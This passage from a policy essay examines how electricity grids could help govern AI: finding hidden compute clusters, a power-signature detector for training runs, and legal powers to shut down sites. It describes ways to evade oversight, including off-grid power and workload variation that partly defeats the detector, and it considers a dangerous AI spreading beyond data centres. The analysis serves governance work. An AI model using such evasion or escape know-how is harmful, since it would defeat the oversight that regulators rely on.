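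These estimates assume that an inspector always recognises a hidden cluster. They also leave out off-grid power, which may be the easiest way to avoid the system. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A determined government might therefore be able to power a large secret site off the grid.

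Utilities have found hidden loads before. BC Hydro compared the electricity that entered local lines with what its customers' meters recorded, and used the gaps to locate cannabis farms that were stealing power. It cut the theft by more than 80%, according to Parshall. But a company that paid for all its electricity would leave no such gap, so investigators would have to rely on how its demand varied over time.

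The other use of electricity data is to check what a known site is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that power measurements might distinguish AI development from deployment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data centres. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls regularly, whereas requests from users arrive irregularly.

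Their software followed this rhythm as it sped up or slowed down. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses defeated it. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the variation also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

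The method is promising because the meter can sit outside the building, where the operator cannot easily tamper with it. The method needs at least two readings a second, while ordinary commercial meters record every 15 minutes or every hour. The faster instruments that FERC and NERC want for reliability might be suitable. But Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other equipment whose power draw has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

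Grid operators could not simply pass their measurements to an AI regulator, because confidentiality rules limit who can use them. Parshall notes that US constitutional protection against searches is weaker for businesses than for homes, and that officials can obtain administrative warrants. Officials would still need a law that entitled them to look for undeclared AI clusters.

### Stopping a site in a crisis

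Section 215A of the Federal Power Act is the American power best suited to this purpose, but it covers only some AI emergencies. If an AI system in our 300 MW data centre were attacking the electricity grid, the President could declare a grid security emergency and the Energy Secretary could order the site to shut down. If the same system were helping someone make a biological weapon, section 215A would not apply because the grid would not be in danger. Section 202(c) would not apply either, because it covers only electricity emergencies.

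Australia's last-resort powers and Britain's pending cyber security bill extend further into a data centre's operations, but a dangerous model that had not compromised a computer system or critical asset could fall outside both.

The grid operator could cut the site's power supply within minutes if it had the remote switch that FERC has proposed, but officials would also need someone to turn off the on-site batteries and generators. The model would remain in storage after a shutdown, and the company or an intruder might already have copied it to another site.

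Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres, but much harder if the system has spread to personal computers. They list shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a last resort that needs research, and doubt whether any method would work against a system that has spread this way. A regional blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, while computers elsewhere could keep running.

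Even a targeted shutdown could cause problems for the grid. After the July 2026 incident in Virginia, PJM needed nine minutes to restore the balance. A government that wanted to stop every AI site in northern Virginia would have to let PJM reduce the load in stages, unless a few minutes' delay would be decisive.

### Are energy regulators the right people for this?

Energy regulators know how to set a voltage limit or divide the cost of a power line, but they have no particular expertise in judging whether an AI model could escape its developer's control or help someone attack a bank. To do so, they would depend heavily on advice from AI companies or another agency. The *NAACP* case suggests that American courts would be unlikely to side with a regulator that took on this task without a clear instruction from Congress.

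Political misuse is an equally serious concern. A minister who can disconnect AI sites might do so to punish a company for criticising the government, and call it a reliability measure. Grid operators need customers to believe that disconnection orders are made for electrical reasons. Developers who feared political misuse would have a reason to withhold data from grid operators or build off the grid, and either response would make ordinary emergencies harder to manage.

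Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, doubts that anyone can govern AI by controlling computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports his view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The calculation for a 20 MW site gives this argument some support, but his view is too pessimistic about the largest sites, which are easy to find and still run much of the world's AI.

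Grid operators have useful practical abilities, since they staff control rooms around the clock, have contacts at large sites and can switch off a particular supply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) finds that regulators increasingly want large computing sites to be controllable and auditable for the sake of the grid. A sensible division of labour would have an AI authority decide whether a system is dangerous and the grid operator only carry out a disconnection at its request.

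Other methods measure AI development more directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what each chip does and let auditors check the records. Dean and Larsen think strong safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Electricity data could help auditors check that a company had not left a whole building out of its logs, but could not replace either measure.

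### Where governments would need new laws

The table separates what governments could try now from what they would need new legislation to do.

| Use | Possible under existing law | Needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI sites | Faster connections for flexible loads in the US; changes to the British queue until December 2028 | In the US, priority for a site because it serves AI |
| Slow the build-out | Limits that reflect scarce power or grid capacity | In most places, a cap whose purpose is to reduce risks from AI |
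| Track clusters | Surveys and registers of large electricity users | Regular reports on training runs, use of grid data by an AI regulator, and searches for hidden clusters |
| Stop a site | Disconnection to protect the grid, and some responses to cyber incidents | Shutdown of the chips and backup power because of what an AI system is doing |

A shutdown law would have to specify who decides that an AI system is dangerous, what evidence they need and how long an order can last. It would also have to cover generators, protect other customers in the same building and provide a quick appeal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should build this legal and technical "Off Switch" before they need it, and that doing so would not commit them to using it. Preparing early would also give legislators time to debate and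 set limits on the power.
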